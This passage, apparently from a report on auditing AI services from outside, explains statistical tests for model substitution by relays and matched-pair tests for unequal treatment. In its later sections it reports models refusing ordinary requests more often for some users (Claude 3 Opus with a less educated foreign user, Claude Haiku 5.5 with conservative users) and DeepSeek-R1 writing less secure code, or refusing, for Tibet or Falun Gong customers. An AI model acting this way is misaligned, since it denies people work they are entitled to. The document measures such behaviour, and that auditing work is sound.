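If a test finds no difference, the auditor can put an upper limit on the effect. Suppose the auditor sends 290 queries from each type of account, and both types have a success rate of 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.5 to +6.5 points, so the auditor can rule out a fall of more than about 6.5 points on questions like these. The operator could still be making 8% of the suspected group's requests fail outright, since this would lower the group's success rate by only 6.4 points.

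A difference that is "not significant" can still be consistent with a large effect. If the suspected accounts score 75% and the controls 80%, the p-value is above 0.05, but the confidence interval extends to a drop of nearly 12 points. The auditor should report the interval along with the test result.

When the treatment is easy to recognise, such as a refusal, and none of n probes shows it, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 3/n. After 300 probes without a refusal, the auditor can be 95% confident that the service refuses fewer than about 1% of such requests. This limit covers only the kinds of request, accounts and times that the auditor tested, so finding no refusals of chemistry questions puts no limit on how often the service refuses questions about training language models.

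To show that two groups get practically the same service, the auditor can run an *equivalence test*. The auditor decides beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then tests the null hypothesis that the real difference is at least that large. If both true success rates are 80%, the auditor needs about 1,100 queries per group for an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 5 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such limits in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference it finds must be a false positive. An auditor can also check for false negatives by switching one group to a weaker model and seeing whether the test detects the change.

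The choice of null hypothesis also decides who has to produce the evidence. Cen and Alur compare it to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the operator complies with a rule, that presumption stands when there is too little data, so the operator has no reason to supply more. If the auditor presumes that the operator does not comply, the operator has to provide enough evidence that any difference is within the permitted limit.

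## Testing whether an AI service runs the advertised model

Researchers who test AI services from outside have mostly checked whether an endpoint, the address through which a program sends requests to a model, runs the model its operator advertises. An operator can cut costs by serving a cheaper or altered model under the advertised name, a practice called model substitution. Relays, companies that resell access to models run by others, can do the same, and their customers can't see where a request goes. Testers therefore compare the endpoint's answers with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the advertised one.

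### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the service picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "blue" has a probability of 70% after "The sky today is" and "grey" has 20%, two identical requests can easily produce different words there. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answers will differ too. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and at zero the service always picks the most probable token.

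Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Different chips may add in different orders. A single chip may also vary its order, because services process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the chip divides up the work. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

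*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 16 models changed their answers to factual questions. Each model was given questions that it had already answered the same way several times. At temperature zero, and always through the same provider, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer to 1.3% of its questions, and GLM-4.7-Flash, a cheap model from the Chinese company Z.AI, changed its answer to 16.2%.

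If the operator revealed the random numbers used to sample each token, a tester with a copy of the model could check an answer token by token, as a method called Token-DiFR does. Without those numbers, the tester has to collect many answers and compare their distributions.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) framed this comparison as a two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing*. They used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, each 100 characters long. They sampled ten continuations of each snippet from both the endpoint and the reference model, which gave them 250 continuations from each. Each continuation was at most 50 tokens long.

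Two long answers almost never match exactly, so the test needs a measure of partial similarity. Gao and colleagues used a simple string kernel, k(y, y′), which counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. They then estimated the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the two sources:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are two answers from the reference model, and q and q′ are two from the endpoint. The first two terms are the average similarity within each source, and the third is twice the average similarity between them. If both sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

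Suppose the prompt asks for a three-letter animal. The reference model answers "cat", "cat" and "cow", and the endpoint answers "dog", "dog" and "cow". "Cat" and "cow" match in one position, as do "dog" and "cow", while "cat" and "dog" match in none. The three pairs within the reference sample have 3, 1 and 1 matches, an average of 5/3, and so do the pairs within the endpoint's sample. The nine pairs between the samples have 7 matches in all, an average of 7/9. The estimated MMD is 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 7/9, or about 1.8.

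To find out whether chance could produce an MMD this large, the tester divides the six answers into two groups of three in every possible way. Four of the 20 divisions give a value at least as large, so the p-value is 0.2. With only three answers from each source, the p-value can't fall below 0.1, however much the two sources differ.

Gao and colleagues tried the full test on models they had altered. Some alterations were watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-made. Others were forms of *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computing time. At a false positive rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. It detected the replacement of one model by another in every trial, except within Meta's Llama family. The power was only 75% when the small version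 of Llama 3.1 replaced one almost nine times its size, or vice versa.

### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

An operator might notice someone sending the same prompt ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once and uses ordinary prompts from real conversations. It works as follows:

1. The tester sends a prompt to the endpoint and generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model.
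2. The local copy scores all 101 answers. For each token, the tester looks up its rank among all the tokens that the model could have chosen at that point, takes the logarithm, and averages over the answer. An answer made up entirely of first choices scores zero.
3. The tester calculates r, the share of the local answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, and breaks ties at random. If the endpoint's answer beats 93 of the 100, r is 0.93.
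4. After 100 prompts, the tester checks whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the endpoint runs the same model.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which compares the sorted values r₁ to rₙ with evenly spaced ones:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

With four prompts, values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.02, while values of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 give ω² = 0.78. The second set comes from an endpoint whose answers are always unusual for the local copy.

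The tester needs a copy of the model and all its token probabilities, so the test works only for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It cannot check a relay that sells GPT or Claude. An audit takes 100 queries to the endpoint and 10,000 answers from the tester's own copy.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with Gao and colleagues' at 100 queries each. They varied the share of queries routed to a substitute model from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rates. When the substitute was a 4-bit version of the advertised model, the new test averaged 39% for Gemma, 59% for Mistral and 64% for Llama, compared with 21%, 50% and 63% for Gao and colleagues' test. The new test was also better at detecting hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safeguards. Neither test averaged more than 9% with 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, so a customer using either one has little chance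 of noticing mild quantization.

### Allowing for honest differences in settings

These comparisons assume that an honest endpoint runs the model exactly as the tester does. But operators choose their own temperatures and repetition penalties, and many add a system prompt (instructions placed before the customer's message).

Adding a system prompt can make a test reject a model that hasn't changed. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added one of three system prompts to five unchanged models: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service text of about 50 tokens. Every rejection was therefore a false positive. Model Equality Testing rejected 10 of the 15 combinations, and the Rank-based Uniformity Test rejected 8. With only the single space added, Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models.

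AgentProv compares models by the software tools they choose rather than by the wording of their answers. Many models now work as agents that call tools to send an e-mail or book a meeting. AgentProv offers, in random order, several tools that would do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending a message. It repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations and compares how often the endpoint and the reference model choose each tool. It told apart all 630 pairs of different models and did not reject any of 36 models when compared with itself. It rejected only one of the 15 combinations with added system prompts.

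AgentProv is poor at detecting partial substitution. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o for some requests, AgentProv detected the substitution at 60% of requests but not at 50%. With the corresponding pair of GPT-5.4 models, it detected substitution at 70% but not at 60%.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for substitution in a much smaller fraction of answers. An unusual setting makes all the answers slightly more or less probable under the reference model, while a substitute produces a few answers that stay improbable at any temperature. The test first finds the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks typical. It then counts the answers whose surprisal, a measure of improbability, is still more than three standard deviations above the value expected under the reference model. To set the threshold for this count, the researchers ran the advertised model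 themselves under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and made sure that its count would exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time under any of them.

On 26 endpoints that the researchers had reason to consider honest, API-TAIL's false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute model, API-TAIL's power, or chance of detecting the substitution, was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, the power was zero even with 400 requests. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds of Model Equality Testing and the Rank-based Uniformity Test to tolerate the same range of configurations as API-TAIL, neither test had any power when 10% of requests went to a substitute. API-TAIL also needs a local copy of the model.

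### Testing closed models

For a model that nobody can download, the reference has to be the developer's official endpoint, which returns only text. Fang and colleagues' method, KBF (Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint), uses questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, which it answers consistently but other models answer differently. GPT-5.4, for example, consistently gives 126°C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Easier questions, such as the boiling point of water, don't work because every model gives the same answer, and very obscure ones don't work because a single model's answers vary. A repeated wrong answer is as useful as a right one because the test only checks whether answers match the reference.

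The tester first has the official endpoint propose facts and keeps the questions it answers consistently. The tester then asks those questions again to measure how often the endpoint contradicts itself and, to be cautious, uses the upper 99% confidence bound on that rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which contradicted itself on 1.3% of 224 questions, the bound is about 4.4%. A relay selling Sonnet fails if at least about 16 of its 224 answers deviate, because a model with a 4.4% rate would give that many deviating answers less than 5% of the time.

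In laboratory tests, KBF detected all 155 cases in which a model was replaced by another in the same price class or a lower one. It also produced no false positives in 44 comparisons of a model with itself, so its actual false positive rate on unmodified endpoints is probably below about 7%. In 30 trials across five role prompts and one plain configuration, KBF again produced no false positives, whereas Model Equality Testing rejected an endpoint that was running the advertised model in 29.

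Substitution was harder to detect when the service sent only some requests to another model. Fang and colleagues simulated this by mixing stored answers. With two rounds of questions, their test reached 95% power only when 15–34% of requests went to the substitute if it was a budget model, or 22–55% if it was in the same class as the advertised one. In a 2025 study of substitution, Cai and colleagues saw the possibility that a service might divert only a small share of requests as a reason to rely on trusted hardware instead.

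IRIS, the test that Zhang and colleagues presented in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimates the fraction itself. Like SLICE, it asks for random output, such as 16 coin flips, because models are bad at randomness in characteristic ways. A classifier learns from labelled answers what the advertised model and likely substitutes produce, and marks unusual answers as "tells". If honest answers are tells at a rate of a, the substitute's at a rate of q, and the endpoint's at a rate of f, the estimated routing fraction is

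(f − a) / (q − a).

Suppose a is 5% and q is 95%. If 26 of 80 answers are tells, f is 32.5% and the estimate is about 31%.

IRIS chooses how many queries to send by using a small trial on known models to predict how quickly errors will fall. In one experiment, this method reached the desired accuracy for 87% of model pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number of queries. Both approaches averaged about nine queries per pair. For a routing fraction of 30%, 80 queries gave an average power of 85% with 1.7% false positives. That average covers only the 218 of 272 pairs that the trial had marked as distinguishable. The excluded pairs included many closely related models, which are plausible substitutes for each other.

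Fang and colleagues got a worse result when they ran IRIS themselves, as it wrongly flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints. Most comparisons between tests come from people proposing a rival test, so their rankings are less reliable than the weaknesses they find.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, aimed for low cost. Their test, distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA), asks five multiple-choice questions with no right answer, such as picking a letter, number or colour, 50 times each. It compares these 250 answers with 5,000 stored ones from the reference. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and the *Cauchy combination* merges them:

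T = average of tan[π(0.5 − p)].

Very small p-values dominate this average. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. One question with a very small p-value is therefore enough to detect a substitute that answers the other four just as the advertised model would.

The researchers tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, running 1,000 audits of each. For the four advertised models in their cost analysis, DFA was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost no more than 5 cents per audit. The accuracy figure averages results for 15 substitutes and one honest endpoint, so the false positive rate could still be as high as 8%. In simulations that routed half the requests to a substitute, the estimate of that fraction was typically off by about 6 percentage points.

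| Test | Reference needed | Queries per audit | False positives in its developers' tests | Partial substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | Local copy | 200 | At most 6.9% on any endpoint | Usually detects 10% |
| AgentProv | Local copy or official endpoint | 1,000 | 0 of 36; 1 of 15 with added prompts | Detects 60–70% in two examples |
| KBF | Official endpoint | About 100–700 questions, ten per request | 0 of 44 | Detects 15–55%, depending on the models |
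| IRIS | Official endpoint and samples from likely substitutes | 80 | 1.7% | Usually detects 30% |
| DFA | Official endpoint or self-hosted copy | 250 | Nominally 5% | Estimates the fraction |

### What audits of real services found

In the laboratory, researchers know which model is answering. In the field they know only whether the answers match the reference.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter 1% threshold, and an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the model. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Amazon's had the next most failures. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of the smaller Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses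 that Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI.

Fang and colleagues tested whether 42 endpoints on eleven relay platforms ran the advertised model, and 12 failed. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 7 of the 10 platforms that sold it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 3 of 11. The other two failures were GLM-4.7. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash passed on every platform that offered them. On one platform, nearly half of the answers sold as Claude Opus 4.6 deviated from the reference, compared with 4.3% for the official model. If every endpoint had run the advertised model, a test with a 5% false positive rate would have failed about two of the 42, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

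*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these audits, covers 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The researchers sent the relays knowledge questions that the official models answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss. They collected official answers alongside each batch, so an update to the official model could not cause a mismatch. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave deviating answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. The p-value for this difference is 0.07, and the researchers did not choose the relays at random, so price may not be a good guide to which relays deviate.

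When the test was repeated 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. A single audit can therefore go out of date within weeks, or may have been wrong to begin with.

Different tests can also disagree about the same endpoint. Wang and colleagues tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Model Equality Testing rejected eight, the Rank-based Uniformity Test rejected seven, and AgentProv rejected two. Five of the nine endpoints reported more input tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests a hidden system prompt. Model Equality Testing rejected all five of these, while AgentProv rejected only one. Hidden prompts probably explain some of the disagreement, but nobody outside the providers knows which models were running.

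### Why a mismatch does not establish fraud

DFA can reject the advertised model just because its settings have changed. Miao and colleagues changed only the advertised model's configuration and ran DFA 100 times under each change. When they told DeepSeek's model to answer directly, use lowercase, choose uniformly or reply in a structured data format, DFA rejected it at least 99% of the time in each case. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under the larger changes, which included adding a long neutral text before the question. A relay might make any of these changes for ordinary reasons.

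A rejection sometimes has a trivial cause. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing rejected a Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face in every trial. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position and ruined the character-by-character comparison. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. Running the same models on a different graphics chip produced rejection rates of 8–14% instead of the intended 5%.

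The reference can change as well. Fang and colleagues retested 11 official endpoints about six months after storing their answers. GLM-5's new answers contradicted its stored ones 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. An auditor still using the old answers could have falsely accused a relay that passed every request to the official model.

Testers also have to decide which changes count as substitution. KBF did not flag any of the nine quantized versions that Fang and colleagues tried, while Gao and colleagues designed their test partly to detect quantization. Either result can be right, because whether a customer who buys "Llama 3.1" is entitled to full precision depends on what the operator promised. A mismatch also does not necessarily mean that the answers are worse. In Gao and colleagues' coding task, the distance between two endpoints' answers accounted for only about 39% of the variation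 in how much their accuracy differed.

Wu and colleagues point out that a relay may have disclosed a fallback model or added instructions as part of its service. They looked for other evidence and found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official endpoint for identical requests. They confirmed from the account balance that one of these relays charged for the extra tokens, but they could not tell whether it had added hidden text to each request or simply inflated the count. Four relays also returned tool calls after the customer had switched tools off. This is easier to judge because the relay has ignored an explicit instruction, whichever model it uses.

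### From model identity to unequal treatment

All these tests check whether an endpoint matches a reference. An operator fails if it gives every customer the same weaker model, even though it treats them all alike, but passes if it gives the tester the advertised model and other customers a weaker one.

To find unequal treatment between accounts, the tester can replace the reference with a second account. In the MMD formula, p is then an answer to one account and q an answer to the other. Model Equality Testing, AgentProv and DFA need only samples of answers from both sides, so they work for closed models without an official copy. Comparing accounts also avoids much of the problem with settings, because a system prompt that the operator adds for everyone affects both samples equally. The tester still has to alternate between the accounts, because otherwise a model update halfway through the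 test could look like discrimination.

Comparing two kinds of query is harder. Answers about chemistry and history differ even when the same model writes them, so the tester has to compare each kind with a reference and see whether only one deviates. Even a deviation in only one kind doesn't prove that the service treats them differently. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the smaller Llama 3.1 model served by the company Groq passed on Wikipedia text and general instructions but failed on programming. Groq may have treated all three alike, since the same quantization can affect some tasks more than others. A better test would pair queries that differ only in the suspected trigger.

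Fang and colleagues came close to testing for unequal treatment when they compared price tiers on seven platforms that sold the same Claude models at a lower and a higher price. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on five platforms at the lower price and on one at the higher. On average, about 16% of low-tier answers deviated from the reference, compared with 5–8% of the others. But the researchers tested each tier against the official model, not against the other tier. Even if both tiers provide the same service, one can fall just short of the threshold and the other just past it. Comparing the two tiers' answers directly would show whether they differ.

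## Changing only the user, the account or the wording

Wehe can use a video with its bits inverted as a control because a network does the same job whatever the packets contain. A language model's task depends on the content of the prompt, so scrambling the prompt destroys the task. Even a small rewording can change whether a difference appears. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) found that ChatGPT suggested a different mix of projects depending on which of two names the user had. When "5" was changed to "some" in the request, the difference disappeared.

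Testers have three substitutes for the scrambled control. They can send the same prompt from different accounts or through different interfaces, such as a company's website and its programming interface (API). If they suspect that part of the prompt triggers the different treatment, they can write pairs of tasks that differ only in that part, such as requests for the same program for a bank in Tibet and a bank in Portugal.

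### Twin accounts on shopping sites

Researchers compared accounts on the web before there were chatbots to test. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, looked for personalised prices and rankings on 16 shopping and travel sites. Two shoppers may see different results because the stock has changed or their requests reached different data centres. The researchers therefore included two accounts with identical settings in each experiment and treated any difference between them as noise. They concluded that a feature such as the browser had an effect only if it produced larger differences than this noise.

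The researchers first recruited 300 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Whenever a participant searched, the researchers' server sent two copies of the search at the same moment, from the same internet address and without the participant's cookies. Nine of the 16 sites gave some participants different results. Real people differ in too many ways to show why, so the researchers also created fake accounts that differed in a single feature. Travelocity charged people using an iPhone or iPad about $15 less for roughly 5% of hotels and didn't mention the discount on the page.

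Expedia was more puzzling, because the control account's results never matched its twin's but did match those of some accounts with other browsers or operating systems. Expedia was running an A/B test, which shows different versions of a site to different users, and had assigned each account to one of three groups according to its cookie. An account that deleted its cookies after every search landed in the three groups 62%, 21% and 9% of the time, and its other results matched none of them. At those rates, two identical accounts would land in different groups more than half the time. Without the twin, the researchers might have reported that Expedia discriminated by browser. Expedia did show some groups more expensive hotels at the top of the page, but it assigned users to groups at random.

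### Many accounts and random assignment

Testers therefore need more than one account of each type when the operator runs experiments. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) describes AdFisher, a program that simulates many web users, each with a fresh browser. In one experiment, AdFisher simulated 1,000 users in batches of ten. Half of each batch, chosen at random, set their gender to female on Google's Ad Settings page, and the rest set it to male. All the users visited 100 employment sites and then collected the ads Google placed on the *Times of India* site.

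The researchers used a classifier to find differences between the ads, so they did not have to decide in advance which ads to compare. They trained it on the ads that 900 of the simulated users had received. It then predicted the gender of the other 100 from their ads with 93% accuracy. To get a p-value, they shuffled the gender labels a million times and checked how often the classifier did as well by chance. They shuffled only within batches, so that changes in the ads between batches could not create a false difference. The p-value was below 0.00005. Most of the difference came from ads for a coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000, which Google showed 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

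When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July 2014, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times. All 48 went to male users, but the classifier's accuracy was just 55% and the p-value was 0.20. The May result could still be right, because advertisers constantly change their campaigns. The researchers could not tell whether Google or the advertiser had caused the gender difference.

AdFisher also found differential treatment that Google's Ad Settings page did not reveal. Simulated users who had visited sites about substance abuse received 3,309 ads for a rehabilitation centre, and the control group received none. The page is supposed to show what Google has inferred about a user, but it listed no interests for either group.

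Test accounts have since become more realistic. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes accounts with American home internet addresses and matching languages and time zones. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model operates each account according to a description of a person's age, gender, race, education, city and politics. The description makes the account behave more naturally, but the tester has to change one attribute at a time to learn which ones matter.

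Chatbot users can also volunteer their own accounts. In the survey for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), participants copied out what ChatGPT had stored about them and any standing instructions they had given it, then all pasted in the same prompt. This captures real histories that fake accounts lack. If each participant also sent the prompt with personalisation switched off, they would serve as their own control.

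### The same prompt through a website and an API

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemini and ChatGPT restrict their answers more on their websites than through their APIs. They wrote 100 questions and statements about religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech, crime and other sensitive subjects. During one week of October 2025, they sent each one to both interfaces from California, in random order. They entered the website prompts by hand because automation failed there, starting a new conversation and clearing the cookies each time.

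Two of the researchers then judged together which answer in each pair was more "moderated", or restricted. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same pairs. The p-values in this table come from an exact paired test on their counts, which excludes pairs that the judge considered equal. Each p-value is the probability that a fair coin would split the remaining pairs at least as unevenly.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | p-value | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter | p-value |
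|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 0.12 | 18 | 13 | 0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | below 0.001 | 78 | 5 | below 0.001 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently stricter than the APIs, because all three judges rated the websites stricter more often. But only Claude's counts are too uneven to be chance, and its verdicts matched the researchers' on just 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier, which labelled each answer on its own, supports the conclusion for ChatGPT, marking 86% of website answers and 26% of API answers as moderated. For Gemini the result was the opposite, with 78% for the website and 89% for the API. The two ChatGPT interfaces certainly behaved differently, since the website's answers were about twice as long, but length does not show which was stricter.

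In the study, each interface answered each prompt only once, so the results don't show how often two answers from the same interface would have differed. The judges chose between labels such as "API more moderated", so they apparently knew which answer came from which interface. The researchers also told both models to act as an expert, but they put this instruction in the system prompt for the API and in the user's message on the website.

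They acknowledge that they should also have included harmless prompts. Suppose a website refuses 18% of sensitive prompts and 10% of harmless ones, while the API refuses 9% and 1%. The website is then 9 percentage points stricter on both kinds of prompt, so the sensitive topic doesn't explain the difference. If both interfaces refused 1% of the harmless prompts, the website would be stricter only on sensitive ones.

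### Describing a different user

Many researchers tell the model who is asking instead of opening accounts. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions and used the same questions without a biography as the control. The questions had known answers, so nobody had to judge the quality of the replies. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education and poor English, compared with 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused such users no more often than in the control, but all three models were less accurate for less educated users on a test of common misconceptions.

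Those models are now obsolete. The biographies were also mostly written by a language model, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that they may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect.

Eloundou and colleagues changed only the name that ChatGPT had stored for the user. They took the first messages of real conversations, generated new answers for users with different names, and had a language model compare the answers in pairs. Because answers vary at random, some pairs will fit a stereotype by chance, so they subtracted the share of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the share that fitted it. If 30 of 10,000 pairs suggest nursing to women and medicine to men, and 25 do the opposite, the net rate is 0.05%.

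Across six models, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for ordinary English prompts. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Response quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. However, the AI judge agreed with human raters less about race than about gender, so the results for race are less certain. The test also can't detect whether models treat people differently because of how they write, since the message stays the same.

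Studies of newer models have mixed results. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that storing a user profile in memory significantly changed how well 11 of 15 models understood emotions, usually for the worse. It also reports that several strong models did better for advantaged users than for disadvantaged ones. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of political questions from users described as conservative and a smaller share of the same questions from users described as liberal.

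But *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found a smaller effect than it had predicted. It measured how often answers left out information that the user needed for a decision when one line in memory said that the user spoke English as a second language, left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. It predicted that this line would raise the rate of omissions by at least 10 percentage points in Gemini and DeepSeek. The largest increase was 8 points, for Gemini and second-language speakers, with a confidence interval from 1 to 15. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured accuracy and refusals instead, so this finding does not overturn their result, but it is a reason not to assume that current models behave in the same way.

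*Remembered as Brief* also shows that memory length can confound a comparison between a new account and an old one. A long memory alone raised Gemini's rate of omissions from 16% to 40%, and adding a stored preference raised it to 63%. A tester who compared an account that had both with one that had no memory would attribute the whole 47-point increase to the preference, although the length of the memory accounts for 24 of those points.

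Real users' wording also reveals something about their background. According to *Lost in Translation* (2026), less fluent prompts get worse answers, even when two Chinese prompts mean the same thing. A person who writes imperfect English may therefore get worse help even if the model makes no inference about where they come from. To separate the effect of fluency from that of background, a tester can state the user's background in a fluent prompt, then send a less fluent prompt that doesn't mention it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) makes a similar comparison between stated identity and dialect. The models asked for clarification mostly when users stated their identity, and the researchers argue that such a request denies the user an answer just as a refusal does. A tester who counted only refusals would miss this difference.

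### Changing only the topic

A matched pair can also keep the task the same and change one detail that should not matter. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to score policies and changed only the country that endorsed them. When GPT-5 had to justify its scores, the same policies averaged about 82 with American or European endorsement, 70 with Chinese and 66 with Russian. DeepSeek's bias was muted when it gave only a number but became clear when it had to explain its answer.

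CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a similar test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 and since replaced by newer ones. The American cybersecurity company combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for and sent every combination to the model five times. With no description, 19% of the answers had security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did, a relative increase of 43%.

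Each description produced 250 answers. If we treat them as independent, this difference has a p-value of about 0.03. That is weak evidence when 120 descriptions were tested, because about six would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Other results strengthen the case, since code for Uyghurs and for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, was also significantly less secure. But the Tibet prompt changed both the place and the type of customer. A prompt about an industrial control system in another country would have been a closer comparison.

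### A worked example

Suppose a tester writes 200 coding tasks in two versions that differ only in whether the customer is in Tibet or Portugal. Both versions name a place, so the prompts have the same structure and almost the same length. In 22 tasks, only the program for the Tibet version fails, and in 8, only the program for the Portugal version fails. In the other 170, both programs work or both fail.

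The exact paired test on the 22-to-8 split gives a p-value of about 0.016. The failure rate is 7 percentage points higher for Tibet, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 12 points.

Ignoring the pairing can hide a difference in treatment. Suppose that 40 of the tasks fail in both versions, which makes 62 failures for Tibet and 48 for Portugal. A tester who compared only these totals would get a p-value of about 0.12 and might conclude that there was no difference.

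Several other causes could still produce the same result:

| Possible cause | How it could produce more failures for Tibet | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The model tries to support Tibetan script, which makes the program harder to write | Try other unfamiliar places, and send the same pairs to other models |
| Memory | The account stores details from earlier tasks and uses them in later ones | Switch memory off or use new accounts |
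| Location | The two versions go out from different countries, and the service handles these differently | Send both from the same connection |
| Order | The Tibet version always comes second, after the account has reached a usage limit | Choose the order at random for each pair |
| Grading | The grader is harsher when it sees the word "Tibet" | Run the programs through automatic checks, or hide the place from the grader |

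Grading needs particular care when a language model does it. CrowdStrike checked its AI judge against a human on 85 answers and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random errors would mostly blur a real difference, but errors that depend on the trigger can create a false one. In the worked example, 152 Portugal programs work. If just as many Tibet programs worked and the grader wrongly failed 9% of them, it would add about 14 failures, which is the entire difference between 22 failures and 8.

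The tester should also send the Portugal version of every task twice and grade these pairs in the same way as the others. If the second copy fails significantly more often than the first, the procedure itself is biased.

### Trained behaviour or an added rule

Even when the trigger is clearly the cause, the model may have learned the behaviour in training without the operator writing a rule about it. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's downloadable weights without the filters that DeepSeek might add to its app or API, so the flaws came from the model. So did its refusals to write code for Falun Gong, which it gave in 45% of cases. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning before declining to help.

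CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on political loyalty may have taught the model to associate these groups with something bad, which then affected unrelated work. The company says it does not have enough information to establish the reason.

Training can also reduce such effects. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after the final stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward preferred answers. They found 3 to 12 times less gender bias afterwards. Before this stage, GPT-4o mini interpreted "44:4" as a ratio of adults to infants for a user called Melissa, and as something to do with chromosomes for one called Anthony. Afterwards it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

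The tester can check a service that runs an open-weight model for an added rule by sending the same pairs to the service and to their own copy of the model. If only the service does worse on the Tibet versions, the cause is probably something the operator added, such as a filter or a hidden instruction, though the service might also be running a different version of the model. For a closed model, the tester has no copy and can only compare interfaces. If the trigger matters on the website but not through the API, the model alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If it matters on both, the tester can't tell whether the cause is the model's training or a rule applied to every interface.

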